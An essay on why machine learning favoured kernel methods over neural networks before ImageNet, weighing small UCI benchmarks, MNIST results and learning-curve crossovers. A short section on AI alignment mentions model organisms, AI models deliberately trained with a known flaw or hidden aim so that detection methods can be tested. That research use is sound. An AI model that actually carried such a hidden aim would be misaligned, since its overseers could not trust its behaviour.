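# Small benchmarks, missing testbeds and neglected directions in machine learning and AI alignment

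## The explanation and the background it needs

Machine learning is the branch of computer science that builds programs by fitting them to examples instead of writing their rules by hand. Neural networks, which are layered models whose internal features are learned from data, now dominate the field, but from the mid-1990s to 2012 most researchers preferred other statistical models. They especially favoured kernel methods, which predict from a fixed measure of similarity between examples, and the most used of these was the support vector machine (SVM). One common explanation is that the field's shared tests were too small to show what neural networks could do, and that ImageNet, a far larger collection of labelled photographs, was large enough to show it. If that is right, a research field can pass over its best method for fifteen years because of the tests it uses. The same could be happening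 in AI alignment, the work of making AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend.

The neglect is puzzling because neural networks already worked. In 1986 David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams published a convincing demonstration of backpropagation, a procedure for training networks with several layers. Bell Labs used it to build networks that read handwritten digits. That technology went into NCR's commercial cheque readers in 1996, as the historian Thomas Haigh recounts in *Between the Booms* in Communications of the ACM. At one point the system, which Yann LeCun largely created, read more than 10% of all cheques deposited in the United States, according to a book by Cade Metz that Timothy B. Lee quotes in Understanding AI's *Why the deep learning boom caught almost everyone by surprise*.

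Yet by the late 1990s most serious machine-learning researchers had given up on backpropagation and thought SVMs had replaced it, according to Hinton's (2012) lecture *The ups and downs of back propagation*. Psychologists still used it to model the mind, and companies used it to detect credit card fraud. Jitendra Malik, a computer-vision researcher who was a sceptic at the time, recalls in Communications of the ACM an inside joke that having "neural networks" in the title lowered a paper's chances at NIPS, the Neural Information Processing Systems conference.

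The recovery began before most people noticed it. According to lecture slides from the University of Waterloo, Hinton, Osindero and Teh showed in 2006 that backpropagation works in deep networks if the starting weights are well chosen. *Deep Learning for AI*, by Bengio, LeCun and Hinton, reports that in 2009 two graduate students slightly beat the best result on a standard speech dataset with networks trained on graphics processors (GPUs). ImageNet came out the same year. SVMs won its competition in 2010 and 2011, a neural network called AlexNet won by a wide margin in 2012, and computer vision switched to neural networks soon afterwards.

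### Training sets, test sets and benchmarks

A program can get every training example right by storing the answers, so its success on those examples proves little. Researchers therefore split their data into a training set, which the program learns from, and a test set, which they keep out of training. The error rate on the test set estimates how well the program will do on new cases.

This habit is more recent than it may seem. In Mitchell's lecture *The History of Machine Learning with Tom Mitchell* (2026), Tom Dietterich, who attended the first machine-learning workshop in 1980, recalls that the field then had no settled idea of a separate test set. Researchers expected a program to recover the one right logical rule, and counted it a failure if it found a different rule that was just as accurate. The textbook chapter *Datasets* partly credits the change to the UCI repository, a public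 collection of mostly small datasets that David Aha, a doctoral student at UC Irvine, started in 1987. The repository let anyone download the same data and compare new results with earlier ones.

A benchmark is a shared task with a dataset and a score, used to compare methods. "Testbed" is a broader term for any shared setting in which people can try rival methods and compare them. Benchmarks became popular in the late 1980s, according to Moritz Hardt's book *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2025), and have since acquired great authority. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) uses Hardt's phrase "iron rule" for the convention that a new algorithm is justified largely by beating the best earlier score.

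There are decent reasons for the convention. Using real data reduces the suspicion that a researcher made up inputs to suit the algorithm, and using a well-known benchmark reduces the suspicion that the researcher went looking for a favourable dataset. But neither precaution solves two problems with small datasets. The first is that a small test set makes comparisons between methods unreliable. With 50 test examples, one mistake moves the error rate by two percentage points, so a two-point gap between methods may be luck. The second is that a small training set limits what a method can learn, and it may limit some methods more than others.

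### How a kernel method predicts

A kernel is a function k(u, v) that gives a number for how similar two examples are. The researcher picks it before training starts. To classify a new case x, the method compares x with every training example xᵢ, multiplies each similarity by a weight aᵢ, and adds up the results:

f(x) = Σ aᵢ k(xᵢ, x)

A positive total means one class and a negative total the other. (Most versions also add a constant, which makes no difference here.) Training finds the weights.

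Take a made-up case with three flowers. Two belong to species A and have petals 1 cm and 2 cm long; the third belongs to species B and has petals of 5 cm. Let the similarity of two flowers be 1 when their petals match and halve with every centimetre of difference. Suppose that training has produced the weights −1, −1 and +2. A new flower with 4 cm petals has similarities of 1/8, 1/4 and 1/2 to the three known ones, so

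f(4) = (−1)(1/8) + (−1)(1/4) + (2)(1/2) = 0.625

and the method assigns it to species B. For a flower with 3 cm petals the similarities are 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4, the total is −0.25, and the answer is species A. An SVM works in this way too. What sets it apart is how it chooses the weights: it looks for the boundary that separates the classes by the widest possible margin, and it usually gives many training examples a weight of zero.

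Training does not change k, so all the assumptions about what makes two examples alike come from the researcher's choice of k. This is harmless for petal lengths, but a good k is much harder to choose for images. If a handwritten 7 is shifted two pixels to the right, it matches the original poorly in a pixel-by-pixel comparison, although any reader sees the same digit.

Early scores on MNIST, a benchmark with 60,000 training images and 10,000 test images of handwritten digits, illustrate how much the choice of similarity measure matters. The nearest-neighbour method labels a new image by copying from the most similar training images, so it depends on a similarity measure just as a kernel method does. In the 1999 table of results that *Datasets* reproduces, it misread 5.0% of digits with plain pixel distance and 1.1% with tangent distance, a measure designed to disregard small shifts and rotations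 (the tangent-distance result used images reduced to 16 by 16 pixels). The improvement came from people building their knowledge of handwriting into the measure.

### How a neural network differs

A neural network with one hidden layer has a formula of much the same shape:

f(x) = Σ wⱼ hⱼ(x)

Each feature hⱼ is a weighted sum of the inputs, passed through a simple function whose graph curves or bends. In the flower example, one feature might be h(x) = max(0, x − 3), which is zero up to 3 cm and rises from there. Training a kernel method adjusts only the multipliers in front of fixed terms, while training a network also adjusts the features, so it could move that 3 to wherever it separates the species best. Deeper networks feed one layer's features into the next. Hinton describes the SVM as a clever reincarnation of the perceptron, the single-layer network of the 1950s, because both have one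 layer of adjustable weights on top of features that do not adapt.

Training starts from random weights. The network processes an example, and a formula measures how far its output is from the right answer. Backpropagation then calculates, for every weight, whether a small increase would make the error larger or smaller. It starts at the last layer and works backward one layer at a time, using the chain rule of calculus. Training then shifts each weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error, and the cycle repeats over thousands of examples or more.

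The 1986 paper included an example of a network learning features that nobody had put in by hand, which Hinton described to Tom Mitchell in the podcast *Machine Learning*. The data were facts about family trees, each a triple of a person, a relationship and a second person, and the network had to predict the last item from the first two. Training turned every person into a list of six numbers, which the researchers could read as sensible properties such as nationality, generation and branch of the family. One of the journal's referees later told Hinton that this example had got the paper accepted. Hinton recalled that there were 112 facts, 104 for training and eight for testing. With eight test cases, a single mistake lowers accuracy by 12.5 percentage points, so the experiment could show that a network was able to learn features, but it could hardly have ranked networks against other methods.

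A model that learns its own features has more to fit, so it needs more data and computation, and two training runs from different starting weights can reach different solutions. An SVM's training problem, by contrast, has a single best solution. According to Hinton's lecture, SVMs attracted people at the time because they needed less expertise, gave repeatable results and had a much better theory.

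### The explanation as four links

With this background the explanation can be set out as a chain:

1. The tests that researchers shared, such as the UCI datasets, were small.
2. On those tests kernel methods did as well as neural networks, or better.
3. Researchers followed the scores when they chose what to work on.
4. A larger test, ImageNet, reversed the ranking.

People who were there have given accounts similar to parts of this explanation. In an interview quoted in Deep Dojo's *A Firsthand History of Deep Learning*, Hinton says that other methods that were easier for a novice "did as well or better than neural nets on many problems", and that interest in networks died. Malik writes that the image datasets before ImageNet had too little training data, and that his colleagues regarded MNIST as a toy. The chapter *Datasets* comes closest to the whole explanation, but it calls the competitive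 scores of SVMs one reason among others for the decline, and the benchmark it names in that connection is handwritten digits, not UCI.

Any of the four links can fail while the others hold. Some shared tests were not small. MNIST was far larger than most UCI datasets, and in its 1999 results table the best SVM and LeCun's network LeNet-5 tied at 0.8% error, with a boosted combination of networks just ahead at 0.7%. Speech researchers had used TIMIT, about five hours of recordings with a fixed split into training and test data, since around 1990. The graduate students of 2009 got their result on TIMIT, so the lack of a test looks like a poor explanation of the delay in speech.

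Published results can show whether kernel methods did as well, though the answer may differ between datasets. Motives are harder to establish. Researchers may have moved to SVMs for the theory and the convenience, regardless of the scores. In 1995 Larry Jackel of Bell Labs bet Vladimir Vapnik, the leading proponent of SVMs, that by 2000 there would be a theory of why large networks worked well on large datasets. Vapnik bet that by 2005 nobody would be using such networks. Both were wrong, and Jackel's bet was about theory rather than benchmark results. However, Malik recalls telling Hinton that the vision community would be convinced by results on the real-world datasets it used. That is fairly direct evidence that scores counted, at least in computer vision towards the end of the period.

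The last link seems the safest, but it also has a gap. ImageNet existed for three years before it reversed anything. A large test can only favour a method that somebody enters, and according to Hinton's interview with Mitchell, LeCun saw that a network could win the competition but found no student or postdoc in his laboratory willing to try. ImageNet also supplied over a million labelled images for training, and without them a network might not have outperformed other methods on any test.

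This last point is probably the most important. In 2012 Hinton said that labelled datasets had been hundreds of times too small and computers thousands of times too slow. The Waterloo slides give his figures as thousands and millions, so they are best read as rough magnitudes. If he was right, the small benchmarks of the 1990s may have correctly shown which method worked better with the data and machines of the day. The mistake was to assume that the result would hold in the future. Hinton made a version of this mistake himself. He told Mitchell that he and his colleagues had not realised that the main thing missing was data and computing power.

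### The same question about alignment

Alignment researchers also pursue rival directions. Some try to read a model's aims from its internal workings. Others develop scalable oversight, meaning methods for supervising AI systems on work that their supervisors cannot check unaided. Comparing such methods requires ground truth, meaning correct answers to score results against. Unlike handwritten digits in a dataset, AI models do not come labeled by whether they have a hidden aim.

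Model organisms are one way round this. Researchers deliberately train a known flaw into an AI model, then test whether a method can find or remove it. The name comes from biology, where laboratory flies and mice stand in for other animals.

Similarly, a correct direction in alignment might be neglected because no existing test shows its advantage. This could happen even when a test has enough examples, if the models it uses are too weak. For example, a method for supervising systems more capable than their supervisors may do no better than ordinary checking as long as ordinary checking still works, and researchers who went by the results would reasonably prefer the simpler method.

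Neglect isn't evidence of merit either. Haigh describes another idea that was fashionable in the early 1990s, artificial life. Its supporters hoped to build a broad science from simulated evolution and self-reproducing programs, but it faded as a discipline. An observer in 2000 would have seen two unfashionable programmes with loyal supporters, and would have needed something other than popularity to tell which one was held back by the lack of a better test.

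## What the UCI datasets were and which methods won on them

The UCI repository's index of 3 March 1990 supports the first step of the explanation, that the shared tests were small. *UCI Repository Of Machine Learning Databases* by Aha (1990) lists 48 databases with a total size of 5,884 kilobytes. The training images of MNIST alone take up about eight times as much, at one byte per pixel. Iris, later the repository's most popular dataset, has 150 flowers. Aha describes a dataset on landing the space shuttle, with 15 examples, as "tiny". The dataset of 8,124 mushrooms, each either edible or poisonous, is listed as a "large database". Many of the others are medical, such as the records of 155 hepatitis patients and 339 tumours in 22 classes, an average of about 15 tumours per class.

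Most UCI datasets are tables. Each row is an example, and each column is an attribute that somebody thought worth recording, such as the length of a petal or a congressman's vote on a bill. Because people have already found many of the useful features, a neural network gains less from learning its own, even when the table has many rows.

Aha started the repository with a few datasets that a fellow student, Jeff Schlimmer, had gathered, and waited until it had at least 25 before publicising it, according to a news article by UCI (2019). The repository spread because it was convenient. Anyone with a network connection could log in as "anonymous" and copy the files. Nearly all of them had one example per line and commas between the values, so a program that could read one dataset could read most of the others.

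The repository also came at a good time. Machine-learning researchers were increasingly concerned about validating their claims, according to a report on a 1987 conference cited in Drummond and Japkowicz's *Warning*. *Warning* also cites a 1988 editorial by Pat Langley that led to a call for more performance testing. The repository gave researchers datasets to test on, and comparisons between algorithms soon became common. The datasets then became more useful as they became familiar, since a reader who had worked with iris could judge a new result on it. By 2019 the repository had 469 datasets and more than 38,000 citations.

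### Rules with a single feature

Some of the datasets were easy as well as small. *Very Simple Classification Rules Perform Well on Most Commonly Used Datasets* (Holte, 1993) tested how well a program could classify examples using only one feature, for example by assigning flowers to species by petal width alone. Holte's program, 1R, builds one rule for each feature and keeps the rule that makes the fewest mistakes on the training data. He compared it with C4, a leading program for building decision trees, which classify an example through a series of tests on its features. He used 14 UCI datasets and altered versions of two of them. He trained both programs on a random two thirds of each dataset, tested them on the remaining third, and averaged the results of 25 such splits.

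1R was 5.7 percentage points less accurate than C4 on average across 16 datasets, but two of them account for much of the gap. On a chess endgame dataset, 1R got 67.6% and C4 got 99.2%. On a set of 47 soybean plants, 1R got 81.0% and C4 got 97.5%. The average gap on the other 14 datasets was 3.1 points, and on iris it was 0.3 points.

A shortage of examples was only part of the problem. The mushroom dataset was the largest of the 16, yet a rule using a single feature classified 98.4% of the mushrooms correctly. Even a hundred times as many examples would hardly have helped distinguish a good method from a very good one. The chess dataset had fewer than half as many examples as the mushroom dataset, but the two programs' scores on it differed by over 30 points.

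Holte found good reason to suspect that machine-learning researchers had prepared the data to make it easy in only two datasets, chess and soybeans. A chess expert had designed the attributes of the chess dataset with the help of a tree-building program. But 1R did worst on these two datasets. Holte concluded that most of the collection was typical of a common class of real problems, though not of hard ones such as predicting protein structure. Nevill-Manning, Holmes and Witten (1995), in *The development of Holte's 1R Classifier*, also found one-feature rules "surprisingly effective" on the standard datasets. They noted that most practical learning programs, including 1R, tend to dismiss a feature that matters only in combination with others.

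### 179 methods on 121 datasets

Two decades later, Fernández-Delgado, Cernadas and colleagues (2014) ran a much larger comparison in *Do we Need Hundreds of Classifiers to Solve Real World Classification Problems?*, testing 179 classification programs on 121 datasets. They took nearly all their data from UCI and added four datasets of their own on fish eggs. The datasets ranged from 10 to 130,064 examples.

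To put easy and hard datasets on one scale, they divided each program's accuracy by the best accuracy any of the 179 programs achieved on the same data. If the best program got 90% of cases right and another got 81%, the second scored 90% of the maximum. A random forest, which builds many decision trees from random samples of the data and takes a majority vote, did best, averaging 94.1% of the maximum. An SVM with a Gaussian kernel, which treats two examples as less alike the further apart their attribute values are, came second with 92.3%. The difference was not statistically significant. The forest did better on 56 datasets and the SVM on 55.

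Holte's result did not hold on this wider collection, where one-feature rules averaged 63.3% accuracy, against about 82% for the best methods and 49.2% for always guessing the most common class. The collection included several problems with many classes, such as identifying the 26 letters of the alphabet or 100 plant species, and a rule that divides one feature into a few ranges is unlikely to do well on those. The later UCI datasets therefore showed a larger gap between good methods and crude ones, but they still did little to separate the good methods from one another.

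The study also left out 25 large UCI datasets because its implementations could not handle them. This makes it harder to tell whether small data held neural networks back, since the large datasets are where a network would have had the best chance to outperform other methods. UCI was also no longer uniformly small by 2013, since about one in seven of the 165 classification datasets it then listed was too large for this comparison.

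Wainberg, Alipanahi and Frey (2016), in *Are Random Forests Truly the Best Classifiers?*, found several errors in the 2014 study's method. The most serious was the lack of a separate test set. The study chose most programs' settings based on accuracy on half of the examples, then reused those examples in the final test. This probably inflated the scores of programs with many settings to tune. The final test sets also overlapped. In the smallest dataset, which had ten examples, two appeared in three of the four test sets and six appeared in none.

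The study also left failed runs out of the averages, so each program's average covered slightly different datasets. Wainberg and colleagues recalculated the averages of the top eight programs on the datasets that all eight had completed, and these ranged from 80.8% to 81.8%. They found an average difference of 0.007 percentage points between the top-ranked forest and the top-ranked SVM.

They also objected that a neural network had the highest corrected average. But that program, an "extreme learning machine", uses a Gaussian kernel, so it belongs with the kernel methods. The highest average accuracy of any ordinary multilayer network in the 2014 study was 80.3%, 1.5 points below the Gaussian SVM. A committee of such networks ranked higher overall but was still worse than the top forest in the corrected statistical tests. The networks' deficit was small but probably real for the software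 of the time.

### A kernel made from a neural network

Arora, Salakhutdinov and colleagues (2019), in *Harnessing the Power of Infinitely Wide Deep Nets on Small-data Tasks*, returned to the same data with newer networks and an unusual kernel. Their starting point was a mathematical result about very wide networks. As the layers of a network become wider without limit and training proceeds in ever smaller steps, the trained network comes to make the same predictions as a kernel method. The kernel in question is the neural tangent kernel:

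k(u, v) = Σⱼ (∂f(u)/∂wⱼ) (∂f(v)/∂wⱼ)

Here f is the network's output and the sum runs over all its weights wⱼ. Each factor measures how much the output changes when one weight changes slightly. A weight adds to the similarity of u and v if changing it slightly moves both outputs in the same direction, and subtracts if it moves them in opposite directions. Two examples therefore count as alike when training on one would also change the network's output for the other. In the infinitely wide case this similarity stays fixed throughout training, so the method can't revise which examples count as alike, as an ordinary network can.

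Arora and colleagues used this kernel in an SVM and tested it on 90 of the 121 datasets. They kept only datasets with at most 5,000 examples, and the median dataset had 583. They also dropped datasets that came with separate training and test sets, because they found that the 2014 study had mistakenly encoded the two sets differently. They trained the new kernel and the networks themselves and took the other scores from the 2014 study. The table shows the average accuracies from both studies.

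| Method | Fernández-Delgado and colleagues, 121 datasets | Arora and colleagues, 90 datasets |
|---|---|---|
| SVM with neural tangent kernel | not tested | 82.0% |
| Random forest | 82.0% | 81.6% |
| SVM with Gaussian kernel | 81.8% | 81.0% |
| SVM with polynomial kernel | 81.2% | 78.2% |
| Multilayer neural network | 80.3% | 80.9 to 81.0% |
| One-feature rule | 63.3% | not tested |

In the right-hand study, which tried two ways of setting the networks' starting weights, all six results lie within four points of each other, and all but the polynomial kernel's lie within about one. The polynomial kernel's accuracy varied far more from dataset to dataset than the others' did, so a few very bad results probably pulled its average down.

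Rankings make these differences look larger than they are. On a dataset about ozone levels, one of the networks was 0.25 points less accurate than the polynomial kernel but ranked 56 places lower, because many programs had almost the same score. Chance also affects the scores. For a method that is right 81% of the time, the standard error on 583 test cases is about 1.6 points, more than the gap between most of these methods. Averaging over 90 datasets reduces the noise, but according to Fernández-Delgado and colleagues, most comparisons used only a few datasets and usually compared a new method with others of its own family.

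The neural tangent kernel was the most accurate on average, although it beat the random forest on only 42 datasets and lost on 40. It also did slightly better than the networks it was derived from. Arora and colleagues suggest that this is because a network's random starting weights make its predictions vary from run to run, which does more harm when there are few examples. The comparison is weakened because the kernel was tuned over 105 combinations of settings and the networks over only 20, and because the tuning followed the same flawed procedure as in 2014.

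### Handwritten digits

MNIST is a different kind of test because it was large for its time and consists of raw pixels. The 1999 scores mentioned earlier come from a table on LeCun's website. *Datasets* reproduces the table as it stood on 2 February, and a selection follows. Each 0.1% of error is ten misread digits.

| Method | Test error |
|---|---|
| Linear classifier | 12.0% |
| Network with one hidden layer of 300 units | 4.7% |
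| Network with two hidden layers, of 500 and 150 units | 2.95% |
| SVM, polynomial kernel of degree 4 | 1.1% |
| LeNet-5 | 0.95% |
| SVM, polynomial kernel of degree 9, with distortions | 0.8% |
| LeNet-5, with distortions | 0.8% |
| Boosted LeNet-4, with distortions | 0.7% |

"With distortions" means the researchers added slightly deformed copies of the digits to the training data. LeNet is a convolutional network, which applies the same small feature detector at every position in the image, so it responds to a stroke in much the same way wherever the stroke occurs.

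In this table, the SVM's 1.1% error rate is well under half the ordinary network's 2.95%, but about the same as LeNet-5's. The choice of network mattered more than the choice between networks and kernels. The best entries of both kinds also relied on people's knowledge that a digit remains the same digit when it moves or bends a little.

According to *Datasets*, kernel methods broke the tie on MNIST and led for a time in the early 2000s, with a 2002 paper by Dennis DeCoste and Bernhard Schölkopf, *Training Invariant Support Vector Machines*. This counts against the idea that neural networks only needed a larger benchmark, since MNIST had 400 times as many training images as iris had flowers, and its input was raw. Convolutional networks now get below 0.5% error on MNIST without much trouble.

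### In what sense the tests favoured kernel methods

The second link of the explanation was that kernel methods did as well as neural networks on the shared tests, or better. They did at least as well in both studies, but whether they did better depends on which networks one means. The ordinary networks in the 2014 study scored 1.5 points below the Gaussian SVM, while those in the 2019 study matched it. The two studies used different selections of data, so the improvement may not be entirely due to the networks, but the newer ones had up to five hidden layers and used training techniques that nobody had in the 1990s. Both studies ran later software on old data, so they can't show what researchers saw at the time. Someone who ran a network on UCI data in 1997 may well have seen it trail by more than either study found.

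A near tie could still have hurt neural networks, because when two methods score the same it is sensible to pick the more convenient one, which was the SVM. Results on the UCI datasets gave researchers no reason to put up with the extra trouble of a neural network. This is a weaker claim than saying the datasets were biased towards kernels, and I think the evidence supports it better.

If researchers had simply followed UCI scores, they should have liked random forests at least as much as SVMs, since the forests were as accurate as any kernel method in the tables. Random forests date from 2001, too late to affect the first years of the SVM's popularity but well before ImageNet. Tree ensembles also did very well in practice. Hollmann, Müller and colleagues (2025) write in *Accurate predictions on small data with a tabular foundation model* that gradient-boosted trees had dominated tabular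 data for 20 years. These trees are built one after another, each correcting the errors left by the earlier ones. The particular prestige of kernel methods must therefore have had sources besides the scores, and the theory behind them is the obvious candidate.

### Small tables today

The same paper reports that a neural network, TabPFN, now outperforms the tree-based methods on small tables. Its developers first train it on millions of synthetic datasets so that it learns the general task of inferring a pattern from a table. A user then gives it a real table with the answers filled in for some rows, and it predicts the missing answers without any further change to its weights. Hollmann and colleagues report that in 2.8 seconds it did better at classification than a combination of the strongest earlier methods tuned for four hours.

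*TabArena* (Erickson, Purucker and colleagues, 2025) examined 1,053 datasets from earlier benchmarks and kept 51. It excluded duplicates, artificial data, image data stored as tables, and anything with fewer than 500 training examples, a rule that would exclude iris. It also found that earlier benchmarks had often used different versions of a dataset under the same name. This made many comparisons between published results invalid, though the ability to make such comparisons had been one of the main attractions of UCI.

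The 2025 version of TabPFN won by a large margin on the 33 datasets that fit its limits of 10,000 training examples and 500 features. Prior Labs, the company that develops TabPFN, now advertises a version for tables of 10 million rows. On the full collection, ordinary neural networks matched or slightly beat boosted trees, but only after the researchers combined several versions of each model. With conventional tuning alone, a boosted-tree program called CatBoost came first. Two of the researchers behind TabArena also helped to develop TabPFN, though the benchmark's code and results are public. None of the 16 models was an SVM, so TabArena does not show whether, or how far, kernel methods have fallen behind.

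Results from chemistry are similar. Raman spectroscopy identifies substances by shining a laser at them and measuring how the scattered light changes colour. Samples take time to prepare, so datasets are small. *RamanBench* (Koddenbrock, Lange and colleagues, 2026) collected 77 of them and ran 28 models on them. The datasets have a median of 235 spectra, each typically a list of about 1,900 numbers. The field's standard method since the 1980s has been partial least squares, which combines the many measurements into a few weighted sums and fits a straight-line relationship to those. It would have led the ranking for most of the past decades, but it now ranks 17th. Pretrained networks such as TabPFN lead, even on datasets with fewer than 50 training examples.

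RamanBench also shows that results on a few datasets can be misleading. An earlier comparison on three datasets ranked SANet first among networks designed for Raman spectra. On RamanBench's larger collection, SANet did worse than another Raman-specific network and worse than the general-purpose pretrained models.

### Kernels or assumptions

Small datasets plausibly favour any method with suitable assumptions built in, because many different patterns can fit a few examples and the method needs some basis for choosing between them. If pretrained networks win on 50 examples, the advantage cannot be specific to kernel methods. An SVM's assumptions come from the choice of kernel, LeNet's from the design of its layers, and TabPFN's from the synthetic tables it was trained on. TabPFN therefore does most of its learning before it sees the small dataset, on data that its developers can generate without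 limit. Nobody had a network like that in the 1990s, and a network that started from random weights had to learn everything from the 150 flowers in the Iris dataset.

The networks that Arora and colleagues trained are some evidence against this view, because they had no built-in assumptions specific to tables and still came within a point of the best method. For a dataset with 16 features and three classes, the smallest of them has nearly 10,000 weights, many times the number of examples in most of the datasets, so by the usual reasoning they should have done badly. Perhaps the way networks train introduces helpful assumptions, which would fit with the success of the neural tangent kernel, or perhaps the datasets were too easy for a model's flexibility to hurt its results.

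Strong assumptions also don't help if they are the wrong ones. Most of the networks designed for Raman spectra did worse than TabPFN, which has no built-in assumptions about spectra. Koddenbrock and colleagues did not test whether TabPFN's lead comes from its network design or its synthetic training data, so explaining the result by the models' assumptions remains a reasonable guess.

On this view, the advantage of built-in assumptions should shrink with more training examples, because a network can then learn the same things from the data. Arora and colleagues found weak evidence of this on photographs, where a kernel of the kind they studied beat a standard network with 640 training images and narrowly lost to it with 1,280.

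## Why the ranking of methods reverses as data grow

A learning curve plots a method's error against the number of examples it trained on. Measured curves often come close to a simple formula:

error(n) = a + b·n^(−c)

Here n is the number of training examples, and a is the error that would remain with unlimited data. The second term is the error that more data removes, where b sets its size and c sets how fast it shrinks. If two methods have different constants, their curves can cross, and the method that was worse on little data then becomes the better one.

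Suppose one method has an error of 0.15 + n^(−0.5) and another has an error of 0.02 + 2n^(−0.4), where n is the number of training examples. With 100 examples, the first gets 25% of cases wrong and the second 34%. They tie at 20% with about 400 examples. With a million, the first is still at 15% and the second is down to 3%. A larger test set would not have prevented a wrong choice, because someone could measure both errors perfectly at 100 examples and still pick the worse method for a million. Comparing small training sets does give a clue, though, because going from 50 examples to 100 cuts the first method's error by 4 points and the second's by 10.

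The usual explanation for such curves is that error has two sources, bias and variance. Bias comes from a method's assumptions. A straight line, for example, can't follow a curved pattern no matter how many points it is fitted to. Variance comes from which examples happen to be in the sample, since a different set would have produced a different fit. A flexible method makes weak assumptions, so it has little bias and a lot of variance. More data reduces the variance but not the bias, which is why a flexible method does worse than a more rigid one on small datasets and better on large ones.

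The near ties on the UCI datasets could therefore come from curves that were about to cross or equally from curves that stay together at every size. Scores at a single size can't distinguish the two.

### A crossover on photographs

Arora and colleagues directly measured a crossover between a kernel and a network on CIFAR-10, a benchmark of small colour photographs in ten classes, with 50,000 training images and 10,000 test images. The kernel was a convolutional version of the neural tangent kernel, derived from a 14-layer network. They compared it with ResNet-34, a standard 34-layer convolutional network. They trained both on random subsets of the training images and tested them on the whole test set.

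| Training images | ResNet-34, accuracy | 14-layer kernel, accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 14.6% | 15.3% |
| 80 | 23.3% | 25.5% |
| 320 | 33.2% | 36.6% |
| 640 | 41.7% | 42.6% |
| 1,280 | 49.1% | 48.9% |

The network's lead in the last row is smaller than the variation between random subsets, so it proves little by itself. Better evidence is that the network gained 16 points between 320 and 1,280 images, while the kernel gained 12. On the full training set, according to earlier work that Arora and colleagues cite, infinitely wide networks of this kind have error rates 6 to 8 percentage points higher than ordinary ones.

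The choice of kernel explains part of that gap. In *Neural Kernels Without Tangents*, Shankar, Fang and colleagues (2020) built a kernel from the same steps as a simple convolutional network: compare small patches, average over neighbouring positions, apply a nonlinear function, and repeat. The best kernel reached 89.8% on the full CIFAR-10, while a Gaussian kernel, the kind that did so well on UCI tables, reached 57.4%. The matching network reached 93.4% with the same training images and 96.0% with further altered copies of them.

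Shankar and colleagues also repeated the experiment on small subsets, and their results make the crossover look less certain. At first their network did much worse than both their own kernel and the one from Arora and colleagues. After they added batch normalisation, which rescales the signals between layers during training, the network beat both kernels on the small subsets too. Where the two curves cross therefore depends on how well people know how to train each method. A network trained with 1997 techniques would presumably have needed more data to overtake a kernel than one trained with 2020 techniques.

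The gap between methods depends on the content of the data as well as the number of examples. Shankar and colleagues ran a five-layer network and its matching kernel on MNIST, and both got 99.5%. On CIFAR-10, the network got 89.8% and the kernel got 85.8%. The two training sets are nearly the same size, 60,000 and 50,000 images, so the wider gap on CIFAR-10 must come from the content, since photographs vary in more ways than centred digits do.

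### The cost of comparing everything with everything

Kernel methods also become expensive as data grow. In its standard form, training starts by computing the similarity of every example to every other, which gives a table of n × n numbers called the kernel matrix. At eight bytes per number, the matrix takes up 8n² bytes:

- 1,000 examples need 8 megabytes.
- 50,000 examples, the size of CIFAR-10's training set, need 20 gigabytes.
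- 1.2 million examples, slightly fewer than in the ImageNet competition's training set, need about 11.5 terabytes.

Solving for the weights exactly takes time that grows roughly with the cube of the number of examples, so going from 1,000 examples to 50,000 multiplies the work by about 125,000. Golikov, Pokonechnyy and Korviakov (2022), in *Neural Tangent Kernel*, judge exact solving feasible up to about 10,000 examples and infeasible from about 100,000. For a network, the time for one pass over the data is proportional to the number of examples.

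Elaborate image kernels are slow to compute because measuring the similarity of two images involves comparing every pixel of one with every pixel of the other. The largest matrices Shankar and colleagues computed took about 1,000 hours of GPU time, for images of only 32 by 32 pixels. The researchers point out that training on altered copies of the images, which improved both their kernel and their network on CIFAR-10, adds almost no computation for a network but a great deal for a kernel. With 100 copies of each image, the matrix becomes 10,000 times larger, and solving for the weights may take a million times as long.

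There are ways to reduce these costs. An SVM program can compute similarities when it needs them instead of storing them all. Another option is to approximate the kernel with random features, a technique that Ali Rahimi and Benjamin Recht introduced. The program draws N random weight vectors wⱼ and passes each example through a simple bent function h, which gives N numbers per example. For a suitable kernel,

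k(u, v) ≈ (1/N) Σⱼ h(wⱼ·u) h(wⱼ·v)

and the approximation improves as N grows. The program then needs a table of n × N numbers instead of n × n. With 10,000 random features, 1.2 million examples take up 96 gigabytes, which a program can work through in batches.

The resulting model has the same formula as a network with one hidden layer, f(x) = Σ wⱼhⱼ(x), except that the features hⱼ keep their random starting values and only the weights wⱼ are trained. Random features therefore reduce the computation a kernel method needs, but the method still can't learn features. To explain why kernels fell behind neural networks on large datasets, we need to know how much each of these two limitations contributed. If computation was the only problem, better approximations would have let kernels catch up.

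### The argument against local kernels

In *Scaling Learning Algorithms towards AI*, a chapter in a book about large-scale kernel machines, Bengio and LeCun (2007) argued that computation was not the only problem with these methods. They accepted that a Gaussian kernel can approximate any function given enough examples, so bias did not have to limit it, but objected that the number of examples needed could be impossibly large.

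The Gaussian kernel is local, meaning that it gives a similarity near zero to any two examples that are not close together. Its width σ sets how far each example's influence reaches. A wide kernel averages over many examples, which reduces variance but blurs detail. For a broad class of such methods, Bengio and LeCun give the expected error, not counting noise in the data, as

error = C₁/(nσ^d) + C₂σ⁴

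where d is the number of dimensions of the input. The first term is variance and the second is bias. As n grows the best σ shrinks, and with the best σ the error falls in proportion to n^(−4/(4+d)). In the learning-curve formula, then, c equals 4/(4+d). With one dimension, halving the error takes 2.4 times as many examples. With ten dimensions it takes 11 times as many, and with 100 dimensions 67 million times as many. The relevant d is not the number of pixels, though. If the data lie on a smooth surface inside the space of all possible images, d is the dimension of that surface, or roughly the number of independent ways in which the images vary.

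They also had a result about functions that change direction often. Along a straight line, a weighted sum of k Gaussians of equal width can cross zero at most 2k times. If the right answer switches between two classes 2k times along some line, a Gaussian kernel method therefore needs at least k training examples with non-zero weights. Bengio, Delalleau and Le Roux had proved this two years earlier in *The Curse of Highly Variable Functions for Local Kernel Machines* (2005). Such a method has to learn a sine wave piece by piece, even though the wave has a short formula.

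The most extreme case is parity, the task of deciding whether a string of d zeros and ones contains an even number of ones. Changing any digit changes the answer, so an example's nearest neighbours all belong to the other class. A sum of equal-width Gaussians centred on possible inputs needs at least 2^(d−1) terms to compute parity, which is over 500 million for 30 digits. If the learner can also choose the centres, d + 1 Gaussians are enough.

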